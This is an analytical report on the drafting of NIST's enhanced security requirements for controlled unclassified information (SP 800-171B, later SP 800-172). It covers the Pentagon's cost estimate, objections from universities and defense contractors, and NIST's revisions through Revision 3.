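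Even a total several times higher might have been worth paying. If preventing one theft on the scale of the 2018 submarine case would save the country $300 million, a $231 million program would pay for itself by preventing one such theft. The $300 million is only a stand-in, since the money spent on a weapon differs from the harm of losing its design, and nobody knew how many thefts the enhanced requirements would prevent. The Pentagon estimated only the cost, so its estimate could not show whether the requirements were worth it.

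### Universities

On 8 July 2019, Brian Kelly, director of the cybersecurity program at the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, sent the analysis to a mailing list of university security staff. He asked whether it was "directly relatable" to their institutions (Kelly (2019), in *800-171B (Draft) comment period closes on 7/19*). EDUCAUSE then joined COGR and three other associations in the letter of 2 August, which argued that the analysis did not directly relate to universities.

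Their main argument was that a university might rarely use the network it had built. COGR accepted that the costs might be justifiable for large defense contractors that routinely handle critical programs, but not for a university that might occasionally have a single grant or contract designated as critical. The arithmetic supports this, since an $825,000 network takes up 27.5% of a $3 million research project but less than 1% of a $100 million weapons contract. A weapons maker can also reuse the network for its next critical program, while a university may not have another.

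COGR also reported that one institution expected to spend $1 million to $3 million a year on a deception network, a threat-hunting team and related steps. Even the low end is more than the Pentagon's average for all 33 requirements together. COGR did not name the institution or explain how the institution reached its figure, and universities had an interest in a high one. The institution may also have priced a program for its whole campus, while the Pentagon had probably priced one for a few dozen machines. The Pentagon could have resolved this disagreement by explaining whether it had counted whole networks or only the isolated parts.

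Reimbursement would not solve a university's timing problem either. COGR noted that many research universities are public and must follow purchasing procedures set by state legislatures, some of which take a year or more for large programs. A university that learned of the requirements only when it received an award could be unable to sign a SOC contract before the project was due to start, even if it was entitled to reimbursement.

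Many universities would never have faced these costs, because properly scoped fundamental research involves no CUI. But some run large defense laboratories, and the Pentagon's model of a contractor with a steady supply of sensitive work may fit those well enough. If the Pentagon expected few or no ordinary campuses among the 80 contractors in its estimate, it could have removed much of the universities' worry by saying so when it published the estimate.

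## What contractors and universities objected to in summer 2019

Thirteen universities sent NIST their own comments on the draft, in addition to the joint letter from COGR and four other associations. *Comments Received on Draft SP 800-171B* (2019) lists the submissions that NIST received between 26 June and 6 August 2019. Universities make up almost a third of the names on the list, although the Pentagon's estimate had counted only defense contractors.

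### 45 submissions and more than 600 comments

The list has 45 entries from 44 parties, because the security company FireEye wrote twice. It includes Boeing, Raytheon, General Atomics, small cybersecurity firms, a few individuals, and trade groups such as the Aerospace Industries Association, for which Luddy had testified in March. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also commented. So did MITRE, although two of its employees had written the draft with Ross and others.

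The list gives names and dates but no positions, so it does not show how many parties opposed the draft, how many wanted changes and how many wanted it stricter. Some security firms on the list may have welcomed the draft, since they could sell the services it called for.

Johnson, writing in the trade magazine FCW, reported a much higher number of responses, more than 600. His article covered a public meeting of the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which advises NIST and other agencies. NIST's *ISPAB August 2019 Meeting* (2019) dates the relevant briefings to 8 August, six days after the comment period closed. Victoria Pillitteri, a NIST engineer and co-author of the draft, said at the meeting that every requirement had drawn more than a dozen comments.

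One count is almost certainly of submissions and the other of individual comments. NIST's comment form had one row per comment, and ND-ISAC (2019) filled in 116 rows in a single submission. If 45 submissions contained 600 rows, the average was about 13 per submission. Pillitteri's remark is consistent with this, because 13 comments on each of 33 requirements come to 429, and the rest could be about definitions and scope.

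The larger number is therefore a poor measure of how many organizations objected. ND-ISAC alone could account for almost a fifth of the 600, and 15 of its first 34 rows repeat the same paragraph, a request that companies be free to manage threats in their own way within a common risk-based framework.

Commenters also had little time. On 10 July, NIST extended the deadline from 19 July to 2 August. Only nine submissions had arrived by the original deadline, and 24 came in on the final day. ND-ISAC complained that NIST had released over 1,000 pages of related drafts at once, and that industry got 45 days to review them while the government got 120. Some of the draft's requirements referred to controls in a revision of NIST's federal catalog that was not yet published, so commenters could not read those controls. COGR asked NIST to issue a clearer draft and then open a new, longer comment period.

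### Who decides, and when a bidder finds out

ND-ISAC put the designation of critical programs at the top of its list of concerns, and COGR gave it more space than any other subject. Commenters wanted to know how agencies would decide that a program was critical and how early they would announce their decisions.

COGR had some reason to fear that each agency would apply its own interpretation. It read the documents that NIST cited on high value assets as suggesting that an agency might treat "adversary and criminal interest" as sufficient reason to impose the requirements. That test would not pick out a few critical programs, because criminals are interested in almost anything they can sell and foreign governments are interested in most advanced research. COGR's own list of fields that adversaries value included artificial intelligence, supercomputers, medicine, specialized materials, genetics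 and agriculture.

COGR also argued that case-by-case designation conflicted with National Archives guidance that bars agencies from imposing safeguards the CUI program does not permit. The Pentagon's information office and its Inspector General disagreed over a similar legal question about passwords. NIST's draft could give agencies a recognized document to cite, but it could not settle whether the CUI rule allowed them to cite it.

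A professor could answer a funding announcement, spend months on a proposal and win the award before the university's contracts office found the enhanced requirements in the draft agreement. EDUCAUSE (2019) described this as the main danger in its summary of the joint letter. COGR explained that universities are used to negotiating inapplicable terms out of contracts, but did not know whether agencies would let them remove these requirements or treat them as fixed.

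Roger Wakimoto, a vice chancellor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted agencies to have to state in the funding announcement whether the requirements would apply. Otherwise, he wrote in a comment that Johnson quoted, applicants might not know "until they are far along in the process of applying". COGR asked for the same thing.

This would have cost the government very little, and it would work well when the agency already knows what it is buying, such as a part for a particular submarine. A broad research call would be harder, because the sensitive idea may come from the applicant, so the agency does not know it has a critical program until it reads the proposal. An agency could still warn applicants that the requirements might apply and pay for the protected network as part of the award.

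Contractors had a related complaint. Inside Government Contracts' *NIST Announces and Seeks Public Comment on 800-171 Update and Related Documents* (2019) advised every contractor to check all future solicitations for the enhanced requirements, including contractors that did not expect to work on anything critical. By the Pentagon's figures, 69,000 companies would be checking for a rule that bound 80 of them. If each company spent half an hour on this question for each of ten solicitations a year, the checking would take 345,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $34.5 million a year, more than half the Pentagon's estimate for complying with the requirements. A narrow rule can therefore be expensive for companies it doesn't cover if they can't easily tell that they are exempt. The half hour is a guess, though, and a standard notice on the first page of every solicitation would cut it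 to seconds.

Hadeka and colleagues doubted that the rule would stay narrow. They noted that the draft was for "a small number of businesses" but warned that, judging by history, it might come to bind more companies.

Most of these complaints concern uncertainty. COGR agreed with the goal of protecting CUI outside government, and ND-ISAC asked NIST to define critical programs, which suggests that it did not want the category abolished. Criteria and early notice would have met most of what both groups asked for on this subject, but would not have helped a covered company that could not afford to comply.

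### The full-time security operations center

The SOC was the requirement that Johnson singled out as a common target, mainly because of its cost to small and midsize contractors.

ND-ISAC also argued that the requirement could weaken a company's overall security. Suppose a company has six security analysts, each working 40 hours a week, to watch 1,000 machines, 50 of which handle a critical program's files. Keeping one analyst on those 50 machines around the clock takes 168 of the team's 240 weekly hours. That leaves 72 hours for the other 950 machines, so nobody watches them for more than half the week. ND-ISAC called this a paradox because a rule intended to improve security raises the risk to every system outside its scope.

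The neglected machines matter to the critical program too, because intruders often break into an ordinary office computer first and then look for a way into the protected network. An analyst who watches only the protected network misses the early part of the attack.

However, the draft did not tell companies to take analysts away from the rest of the network. The same analysts can watch alarms from the covered segment and the rest of the network, and a sensible company would have them do so. The objection is strongest if the agency or an inspector expects a dedicated team for the covered segment, or if extra duties such as threat hunting use up the analysts' time. NIST could have addressed it by stating that one SOC may serve the whole company.

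ND-ISAC expected companies with an existing SOC to have an advantage, which could leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers over several competitions. The warning is more credible because ND-ISAC's members presumably include companies that would benefit.

ND-ISAC and COGR objected mainly to the form of the requirement, judging by the changes they requested. ND-ISAC suggested dropping it or replacing it with a duty to maintain "situational awareness capabilities" run by a SOC that each organization would define for itself. It wanted the text to cover contractors ranging from large ones whose offices in different time zones take turns on watch to small ones that use outside services and free software. COGR wanted universities to choose their own mix of people and technology. It argued that automated tools could often detect, alert and respond, and that industry was moving in that direction.

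COGR's version would probably have worked against ordinary attacks, since software can block a known malicious program with nobody on duty. But the enhanced requirements were meant for attackers who take care not to trigger alarms. If somebody logs in with an administrator's real password at 3 a.m., a tool can flag it, but in 2019 a person usually had to find out whether it was the administrator. If that person starts work at nine, the intruder has six hours. An on-call analyst would shorten the delay at a fraction of the cost of a night shift, and a requirement that set a maximum response time would have let companies choose between the two.

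### Techniques that ND-ISAC thought would do little

In its covering letter, ND-ISAC wrote that the twice-yearly refresh, diverse components and the two-person rule would "minimally impact" the APT, the attacker they were meant to stop. This objection is about effectiveness, not cost or scope, so if it is right, no company should have to follow these requirements, however important its program.

The value of a twice-yearly refresh depends on how long the attacker needs to stay. Suppose a company wipes and reinstalls all its machines every 182 days, and an intruder arrives on a random day. If the intruder needs two weeks to find and copy the files, the chance that a refresh interrupts the work is 14 in 182, or about 8%. If the intruder needs three months, the chance is one in two. An intruder who wants to stay for a year has to survive at least two refreshes. The measure rarely interrupts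 a quick theft, but it is much more useful against the long stays that Metzger described in 2018. It also works only if the company refreshes connected machines at about the same time. If it refreshes a few each week, the intruder can move to a machine that has already been cleaned.

ND-ISAC makes a good case against requiring diverse components. A state attacker targeting one company can study which products the company uses and bring a separate tool for each. Diversity still makes the attack more expensive, but it also raises the company's maintenance costs.

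ND-ISAC is less convincing on the two-person rule. Two-person approval of changes to audit records and backups would be worth keeping even if the rest of the rule were dropped. ND-ISAC's detailed recommendation was also milder than its letter. It suggested either deleting the requirement or allowing other "control processes" in place of a second person.

ND-ISAC objected to the deception requirement because of legal risk as well as cost. It wrote that decoys, concealment, misdirection and tainting need extraordinary rules and attention to prevent liability, and that in its experts' experience the government normally specifies such measures itself in contracts for national security systems. It asked NIST to delete the requirement, which it marked "critical" because of the effects on the aviation, defense and manufacturing sectors.

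These sectors build things from drawings. If a company plants a false drawing of a valve to mislead a spy, and one of its own engineers or a supplier uses it, an aircraft may end up with a faulty part. A marked file that sends a signal from a thief's computer may also raise questions under laws against unauthorized access. A decoy server that contains nothing of use carries much less risk, because an employee who stumbles on it loses only a few minutes. NIST could have kept decoys and left planted drawings to contracts where the government asks for them and accepts responsibility.

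### How ND-ISAC rated the requirements

ND-ISAC attached a sheet in which specialists from its member companies rated each of the 33 requirements low, moderate or high for its security value and for its effects on users, operations (hardware and software), administrators, cost and the supply chain. A good requirement would rate high for security value and low for the other five.

| Requirement | Security value | Users | Operations | Administrators | Cost | Supply chain |
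|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access only from devices the organization owns, provides or issues | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | High | High |
| Full-time SOC | Moderate | Low | High | Low | High | High |
| Response team that can reach any named location in 24 hours | Low | Low | Moderate | Low | High | High |
| Twice-yearly refresh from a trusted copy | Low | High | High | High | High | High |
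| Enhanced screening of staff | Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Deleting CUI that is no longer needed | Low | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |

ND-ISAC gave the twice-yearly refresh the worst possible combination of ratings. It rated the SOC moderate in value, despite the complaints about it, and did not expect it to cause problems for ordinary users. The response team was expensive and, in the raters' view, of little use. ND-ISAC proposed requiring the team only to handle incidents within 24 hours, so that specialists could work remotely instead of flying to a site.

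The device rule was rated high for both value and cost. Jason McNew, chief executive of Stronghold Cyber Security, told NIST that any policy allowing staff to use their own devices "goes out the window with this one". ND-ISAC suggested also permitting devices that the organization had "evaluated and approved". This would help a visiting engineer with a well-managed laptop from another company, but it is weaker than the original rule because the organization does not control what the owner installs after approval. McNew's objection is also much weaker given the rule's limited scope. The pump maker with 12 people on a submarine contract would have to issue 12 laptops, and its other 188 employees could work as before.

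ND-ISAC did not explain how it arrived at the ratings, and companies that would have to pay for the requirements had a reason to rate the burdens high. The low value it gave to deleting old CUI is especially hard to understand, because a company that keeps ten years of drawings on a server can lose all of them in one break-in.

ND-ISAC's recommendations are more favorable to the draft than the ratings suggest. It rated threat hunting high in value and asked only to move the requirement, with NIST's wording unchanged, to the section on incident response. It also accepted annual penetration tests if they covered only critical programs or high value assets and each organization defined them for itself. It suggested either deleting the isolation requirement, which the Pentagon had named as the main cost, or changing "physical and logical" to "physical or logical", so that a company could separate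 its networks with software alone.

It recommended dropping the requirements for diverse components, unpredictability, deception and the twice-yearly refresh. For all but deception, it suggested that the company could consider the technique in its risk assessment instead.

Several of ND-ISAC's other proposed deletions would have made the rules broader. It proposed moving the two training requirements, the trusted repository of approved components and the deletion of old CUI from the draft into SP 800-171 itself. This would avoid duplication, since the baseline already covered training and the disposal of storage media. But SP 800-171 binds every contractor that holds CUI, so requirements that the Pentagon expected to impose on 80 companies would have applied to 69,000. The change would have burdened a small machine shop much more than NIST's draft. ND-ISAC probably regarded all four requirements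 as ordinary good practice, which was reasonable for training and deletion, but it did not discuss what the change would cost the small companies on whose behalf others were objecting to the SOC.

### Laboratories and fundamental research

Wakimoto wrote that his research team had won hundreds of millions of dollars in federal funding in 2017. He also wrote that the enhanced requirements "may inflict unintended consequences on fundamental research", which is work whose results researchers are free to publish. He said it was unclear whether the requirements applied to basic research or to academic institutions that use federal money.

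Read strictly, the draft's requirements did not apply to fundamental research, which involves no CUI. COGR knew this but worried that some agencies would designate such research anyway because a foreign state was interested in it. It argued that this would violate National Security Decision Directive 189, a 1985 presidential directive under which the government is supposed to use classification when it must control fundamental research. COGR asked NIST to state in the publication that the requirements were inappropriate for fundamental research. This statement would only have repeated what the rules already implied, but a university's contracts office could have shown it to an over-cautious agency.

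COGR also objected to the requirements themselves, even for university projects that did involve CUI. Many laboratories depend on expensive instruments, such as lasers and mass spectrometers, that several groups share and reconfigure for each project. COGR said that many of these devices have no fixed baseline to restore, so reverting them would be prohibitively expensive and cause long delays. This is a stronger argument against the twice-yearly refresh than any in ND-ISAC's letter. Technicians can replace an engineer's laptop with a clean copy in a couple of hours, but a research group may have spent months adjusting the computer that runs an instrument.

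The draft partly addressed this problem. Another requirement let organizations put industrial equipment and connected devices that could not meet the security rules on separate, purpose-specific networks. If a laboratory instrument counted as such a device, the university could isolate it, but the draft did not make clear whether isolation would also excuse the instrument from the refresh. The draft also mentioned equally effective alternative measures, and COGR asked for examples and for guidance on how to judge equivalence. Without that guidance, a university that proposed an alternative would depend on the opinion of a contracting officer who might know little about security or the instrument.

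Other parts of COGR's letter are less persuasive. It described three of the requirements as counterintelligence (deception, unannounced phishing tests, and continuous vetting of staff) and asked how they would fit with academic freedom. That question would be reasonable if the requirements covered a whole campus, but they would apply to a network that holds a critical program's CUI, and a researcher who agrees to work there has already accepted limits on whom to talk to and what to publish.

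COGR also suggested that the government could classify information that needed more protection, instead of adding another set of rules between ordinary CUI and classified information. Universities would then not have to run two kinds of CUI environment. The 2018 submarine theft gives the idea some support, because officials considered the stolen unclassified files classified when taken together. But classified work requires security clearances and approved facilities, and it excludes most foreign students and staff, so this alternative would probably have been worse than the draft for the many universities that do no classified research on campus.

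COGR cited a recent report's finding that universities were more compliant with SP 800-171 than other types of defense contractor. It asked for adoption in stages over several years, which it thought would be necessary because even companies with large security budgets might struggle with measures such as moving target defense. Phasing would suit an organization that expects to do critical work regularly, but it would be harder to justify for a three-year project, since the sensitive data might leave the university before the last protections were in place.

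### The Pentagon's answer about the lowest tier

On the morning of Pillitteri's briefing, Katie Arrington, a cybersecurity adviser in the Pentagon's acquisition office, spoke to the same advisory board about the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program the Pentagon was then designing to check contractors' security. She said adversaries were trying to break into the nuclear triad (the country's land-based missiles, submarines and bombers) through small suppliers at the bottom of the supply chain, not at the triad's highest point. "They're going to the lowest tier to gain access, and they're patient," she said.

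Johnson thought contractors' complaints would find little sympathy in the Pentagon or Congress after a long campaign of Chinese digital espionage. Arrington's remark is a good reply to anyone who wanted to exempt small companies because a SOC is expensive. If a 30-person firm holds the drawings for a submarine component, an attacker will prefer to steal them from it rather than from a prime contractor with hundreds of security staff. The Pentagon's estimate was consistent with this, since 50 of its 80 companies had no more than 50 endpoints.

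But small suppliers also pose another risk, which the enhanced requirements do not address. An attacker may break into a company that holds nothing important and use its email account or network connection to reach a customer that does. The draft would not apply to such a company because it holds no CUI from a critical program. Extending the top tier to all such suppliers would require thousands of small firms to run threat-hunting teams and decoys. The Inspector General's audit, published midway through the comment period, had found contractors without multifactor authentication, and making sure these suppliers met the baseline was a cheaper remedy. Arrington's point is therefore a better argument for checking every contractor's basic security, which was the purpose of CMMC, than for the new requirements.

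Her remark also strengthens one of the objections. If attackers are patient and look for the weakest way in, a company that moves its analysts from the ordinary network to the protected one makes the ordinary network a better place to start, as ND-ISAC had warned. Nor does her remark resolve the commenters' question about designation. A small firm at the bottom of the supply chain is usually the last to learn what its part is for, and the Pentagon could hardly expect it to prepare for such attackers without telling it that it was a target.

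## How NIST answered, from SP 800-172 to its third revision

NIST published a second draft on 6 July 2020, eleven months after the comment period closed, and the final text on 2 February 2021. It gave the document a new number, SP 800-172, and a new title. NIST kept all eight of the requirements that commenters had disputed most, but removed the fixed numbers, such as 24 hours and twice a year. It left federal agencies to decide which requirements to use and how strict most of them would be.

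*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020) lists four changes NIST made because of the comments. NIST updated the guidance on scope, made the selection of requirements more flexible, put blanks into some requirements, and noted under each requirement how it should affect an attacker.

### Eight disputed requirements

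The final text, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), has the same title as the July 2020 draft. The table compares the final text with the June 2019 draft.

| Requirement | June 2019 draft | February 2021 final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC hours | Full-time | Blank for the operating period | Given a blank |
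| Response team | Able to reach any location the organization names within 24 hours | Deployable within a period left blank | Softened and given a blank |
| Two-person approval | For critical or sensitive operations | The same | Kept |
| Device ownership | Only devices the organization owns, provides or issues | The same | Kept |
| Isolation | Physical and logical | Physical, logical or both, with the techniques left blank | Softened and given a blank |
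| Deception | Misdirection, tainting or disinformation | Means left blank | Given a blank |
| Diverse components | Diversity to stop malicious code from spreading | The same aim, with the components left blank | Given a blank |
| Rebuilding from a trusted copy | At least twice a year | Systems and frequency left blank | Given a blank |

The blanks first appeared in the July 2020 draft, which already had the final wording of the SOC requirement. Inside Government Contracts' *National Institute for Standards and Technology Releases Draft of NIST SP 800-172* (2020) printed that requirement beside the equivalent rule in the Pentagon's CMMC program, which called for a round-the-clock response. The Pentagon had therefore chosen the strictest value for a blank that NIST was just introducing.

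The change to the isolation requirement probably saved companies the most money, because the Pentagon had named isolation as the main cost of the 2019 draft. ND-ISAC had asked NIST to replace "physical and logical" with "physical or logical", and NIST in effect did so. Under the final text, a company could keep a critical program's files in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) on an engineer's existing laptop instead of providing a second computer, if the agency accepted that technique. This less expensive option is also weaker, because logical isolation depends on software that, as NIST warned, attackers may then target.

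NIST did not accept ND-ISAC's suggestion to admit devices that an organization had merely "evaluated and approved", explaining that outside devices make it harder to check a machine's condition before letting it connect. NIST also kept two-person approval unchanged, although ND-ISAC had said it would do little against state hackers. NIST justified it mainly as protection against disloyal employees, which ND-ISAC's objection does not address.

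NIST also kept the other three techniques that ND-ISAC thought would have little effect or wanted to drop (diversity, deception and rebuilding), but described milder ways to use them. Diversity does not require several operating systems, and a company could, for example, use different antivirus products on servers and laptops. NIST conceded that small organizations might find diversity impractical. For disinformation, it called for companies to coordinate with the agency that required it and plan how to keep false files away from their own staff. That would reduce the risk of an engineer building a part from a planted drawing, but it does not settle who pays if that happens.

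However, this advice appears in the discussion sections under the requirements, and NIST described those sections as informational only. A small company could quote the passage on diversity to an agency, but the agency would not have to follow it.

NIST answered the charge that some measures would not work with its notes on attackers. These list five possible effects: a measure can redirect attackers, preclude an attack, impede it, limit the damage, or expose the intruder. NIST credited rebuilding with three of these effects (preclude, impede and limit) and diversity with four. It cited its own engineering guide for the categories and reported no trials of how much any measure slows a real intruder. The notes are useful for spotting a one-sided set of defenses, but they don't refute ND-ISAC's argument.

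The number of requirements rose from 33 in the 2019 draft to 34 in the final draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Enhances Final Draft of NIST SP 800-172, Enhanced Security Requirements* (2020), and 35 in the final text. The increase seems to come from splitting requirements, not from adding new demands. For example, the 2019 draft put unpredictability and moving target defense into one requirement, while the final text has a separate requirement for relocating systems and data.

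### Blanks that the agency fills in

NIST calls the blanks organization-defined parameters. Of the 35 requirements, 24 have at least one blank or list of options. For instance, the 2019 draft's annual penetration test became a test at whatever frequency the agency sets.

Under the final text, the federal agency fills in the blanks, although their name suggests that the contractor does. The agency writes the values into the contract and "should" coordinate them with the contractor. NIST's July 2020 announcement gave a similar impression to the name, since it described the blanks as giving organizations flexibility to set the values. The announcement was written for worried contractors, and some of them may have expected more control than they got.

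The blanks help NIST because it writes for every federal agency and has no good way to choose one number for all of them. Six months between rebuilds may be too long for a laptop that holds a submarine design and too short for a laboratory instrument that takes months to adjust. An agency can now set different periods for the two, or leave the instrument out. This resolves much of COGR's objection about shared research equipment, if the agency's staff understand the equipment.

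However, the cost of meeting the same numbered requirement can now vary greatly. At $100,000 per analyst, a round-the-clock SOC costs $420,000 a year, while one staffed ten hours each weekday costs $125,000. A bidder can't price the requirement until it sees the value in the blank, so early notice matters more than it did under the 2019 draft.

The value of a measure varies just as much. If an intruder needs two weeks to copy a program's files, a rebuild every 30 days has about a 47% chance of interrupting the theft, while a yearly rebuild has about a 4% chance. A company could comply with the requirement on either schedule, so compliance alone is weak evidence of how well the files are protected.

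Blanks also create problems for a company that works for more than one agency. Suppose the pump maker with 12 people on a submarine contract wins a second critical contract from another agency, and the same 12 people do the work on the same protected network. If the Navy requires a rebuild every six months and the other agency requires one every month, the company would have to rebuild monthly. At two hours per laptop, the annual work would rise from 48 hours to 288. The company could avoid this only by building a second protected network, which would cost more than the extra hours. COGR had feared that each agency would apply its own interpretation, and the blanks allow such differences by design.

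Two-person approval covers "critical or sensitive" operations, which the final text does not define. Because the requirement has no marked blank that an agency must fill in, nobody has to settle what those words mean before the contract starts. The contractor may reasonably decide that they cover backups and audit records, and an inspector may later decide that they cover much more.

### Choosing some requirements and leaving others

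The other structural change lets an agency select only some of the 35 requirements. NIST wrote that it did not expect agencies to select all of them and told agencies to choose according to their missions and the risks. It set out four steps: select the requirements, fill in the blanks, write guidance if needed, and put the result into the contract.

Letting agencies choose individual requirements helps with complaints about both cost and effectiveness. An agency that agrees with ND-ISAC about diverse components can leave them out. An agency that funds a small university project can require isolation, a SOC and threat hunting without requiring planted decoys. The 2019 draft had seemed to present the requirements as a package, and the Pentagon's estimate priced them that way.

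But NIST set no minimum. An agency could write three inexpensive requirements into a contract and describe the contractor as meeting SP 800-172. NIST only recommended a balance among the three parts of its strategy (keeping intruders out, limiting the damage, and surviving an attack) and warned that some requirements depend on others.

Rebuilding, for example, depends on a separate requirement to keep the clean copy in a trusted repository. If an agency selects rebuilding but not the repository, an intruder who has tampered with the stored copy gets back in with every rebuild. The company would then rebuild twice a year, or as often as the agency asks, for very little protection. NIST left agencies to work out most of these dependencies when choosing requirements.

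Some contracting offices also probably lack the necessary expertise, since some had not known which of their contracts involved CUI. Under SP 800-172, an agency has to decide whether a program is critical, choose among 35 requirements and set values for up to 24 of them. A department can do this once for all its contracts, as the Pentagon later did when it selected 24 requirements for CMMC. An agency with one or two critical programs has less reason to make the effort and would probably copy another agency's list.

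Contractors also seem to have lost a small point between the July 2020 draft and the final text. In the draft's introduction, Ross and colleagues wrote that the agency would convey an "agreed-upon set" of requirements to the contractor, which implied some negotiation. The matching passage in the final text omits those words and provides for consultation about how the requirements will apply to subcontractors. This is more useful to a large contractor with many suppliers than to a university that wants to remove a requirement from its own grant.

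NIST did more for organizations that lacked the staff to comply. The final text lists services they can buy, including threat hunting, monitoring and recovery after an attack. A parent company or prime contractor may provide them. A weapons maker could extend its own security operations center to cover a 30-person supplier. This would be much cheaper than having the supplier build one and would probably work better, but it would also make the supplier more dependent on one customer.

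### The scope and the power to designate

The new title dropped the words "for Critical Programs and High Value Assets", but the requirements still applied only to CUI associated with a critical program or high value asset. A federal agency still had to impose them in a contract, grant or other agreement.

NIST also explained the limit more clearly. It assumed that no category of CUI needs extra protection for its own sake, but that information associated with a critical program needs more because a state attacker is more likely to target it. The upper tier therefore depends on who is likely to attack as well as how much harm a theft would do. This supports a narrow scope, but it requires an agency to judge what foreign intelligence services want, which it may know little about.

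The final text made the scope a little clearer for contractors. COGR had been unable to tell whether the requirements would cover isolated parts of a network or all of it. The final text allows an organization to put its critical CUI in a separate security domain, physically or logically, and apply the enhanced requirements only there. The pump maker could therefore rely on that text if an official insisted on covering all 200 employees.

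The final text is slightly broader in scope than the July 2020 draft. The draft's text box on scope said that the requirements applied "only" to components that handle or protect critical CUI. The February 2021 box dropped "only" and added outside services that handle the information or protect the system. Elsewhere, NIST also mentioned components that offer a direct path of attack to the protected ones, for example because the two trust each other's logins. If the pump maker's protected network accepts logins from its office network, an agency could use this passage to apply the requirements to part of the office network. This makes sense for security, but it gives companies another reason to keep the two networks truly separate.

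Contractors had asked above all for criteria for critical programs, but NIST changed very little on this point. It wrote that SP 800-172 gives no guidance on which programs are critical or which assets are of high value, and that the organizations imposing the requirements decide. A footnote does quote the Pentagon's definition, under which a program is critical if it "significantly increases capabilities" and makes missions more effective, or if it keeps an essential system useful for longer than expected.

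The definition helps only to a limited extent. A new missile submarine clearly qualifies. A repair program that keeps an old fighter flying for another decade probably does too, though it would have been hard to classify in 2019. It remains unclear whether a bearing used in forty kinds of vehicle qualifies. The definition is also broad, because most weapons programs aim to increase some capability and "significantly" is nearly the only limit. NIST added that definitions may vary between organizations, so another agency need not use the Pentagon's.

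The timing problem also remained. Wakimoto and COGR had wanted agencies to state in a funding announcement whether the requirements would apply, but none of NIST's four steps for agencies involves telling bidders before the contract. The three main chapters of the final text also do not mention fundamental research, although COGR had asked for a sentence stating that the requirements were inappropriate for it.

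### Moving requirements between the tiers

NIST also rejected ND-ISAC's proposals to move four requirements from the draft into the baseline. The two on training, the one on the trusted repository and the one on deleting old CUI all stayed in SP 800-172.

In a 2023 letter, the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) and the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), two trade associations, asked for a change in the opposite direction, moving a costly baseline requirement into SP 800-172. Such a change can greatly reduce total costs. If a requirement costs $10,000 per company, applying it to all 69,000 contractors that hold CUI costs $690 million, while applying it only to the 80 in the Pentagon's estimate costs $800,000.

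Industry was therefore using the narrow tier to argue for a lighter baseline. Moving a requirement to the upper tier makes sense if it mainly helps against state hackers, because most of the 69,000 companies would otherwise pay for protection they hardly need. The move is harmful if the requirement also stops ordinary criminals, or if attackers reach important companies through less important ones, as Arrington had warned. Without an upper tier, anyone who thought a requirement too expensive would have had to argue for deleting it. SP 800-172 let them argue that the requirement was valuable but belonged elsewhere, which is a much easier case to make. A government that creates a top tier should expect such requests and judge each one by what the baseline would lose.

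NIST also added organization-defined parameters to the baseline when it issued the third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024 (Friedman, 2024, *Final update to NIST CUI publications features 'organization-defined parameters'*). NIST explained that they let agencies adapt requirements to their missions and manage risk. The uncertainty they create in the upper tier affects a few companies that can negotiate with an agency about a particular program, but in the baseline it could affect any contractor that holds CUI, including small suppliers with no chance to negotiate. The argument for using the same parameter values across the government is therefore stronger in the baseline than in SP 800-172.

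### Revision 3

In November 2024, NIST published *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2024), an initial draft of the replacement for the 2021 text. It issued a second draft on 29 September 2025 and the final version on 13 May 2026. NIST numbered the new text Revision 3 to match the baseline's revision number. There was no Revision 1 or 2, although some lawyers call the 2021 text "Revision 2".

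*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) summarized for reviewers of the second draft what had changed since 2021. NIST had removed outdated and redundant requirements and made the rest more specific, to reduce ambiguity and clarify what an assessor should examine. It had added requirements based on recent threat intelligence and data from real attacks. It had also added requirements to protect the integrity and availability of information, which means keeping it unaltered and usable, as well as secret. The 2021 text had already named integrity and availability as goals in its introduction, but the baseline requirements it built on were mainly about secrecy.

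The draft also added three families of requirements, covering planning, the acquisition of systems and services, and supply chain risk. NIST had left the first two out of SP 800-172 in 2021, following the rules it had used to select the baseline. With these additions, the chapter of requirements grew from 21 pages in 2021 to about 70 in the September 2025 draft.

A new appendix listed every organization-defined parameter in one place. This helps a little with the uncertainty about blanks, because a bidder can use the list to ask the agency for each value, and an agency can see which decisions it has not yet made.

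These drafts received far fewer comments than the 2019 draft. One day before the 14 November 2025 deadline for comments on the second draft, NIST extended it to 16 January 2026. NIST's *Public Comments Received Draft SP 800-172 R3* lists 15 submissions on the second draft, compared with 45 on the 2019 draft. The Department of Energy commented on 14 November, the Navy on 19 November, Google on 25 November, and AIA and NDIA on the last day. The list gives names and dates but not positions, so it does not show whether the commenters wanted more requirements or fewer.

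Thirteen universities sent NIST their own comments in 2019, but only Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins appear on the lists for the two Revision 3 drafts, and their entries seem to come mostly from their defense research laboratories. Perhaps few grants ended up with the enhanced requirements that universities had feared. Universities may also have decided that the Pentagon's certification rules mattered more to them than NIST's text. Gary Guissanie and Ryan Wagner, two co-authors of the 2019 draft, commented under their own names, Guissanie on both Revision 3 drafts and Wagner on the first.

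The final version has many more requirements than its predecessor. In a client alert, *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), the law firm Wiley counted 80 additions, 12 withdrawals and 12 significant changes. If Wiley counted requirements the way NIST numbers them, the total rose from 35 to 103, nearly as many as the 110 in the second revision of the baseline. Wiley noted that much of the new material concerns suppliers and purchasing, and NIST also pointed to access controls, network segmentation and the management of equipment.

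Although the list of requirements grew, Pillitteri and Ross (2026), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, still limited them to CUI associated with a critical program or high value asset. They wrote that the requirements apply only when a federal agency selects and requires them, and that agencies are not expected to select them all.

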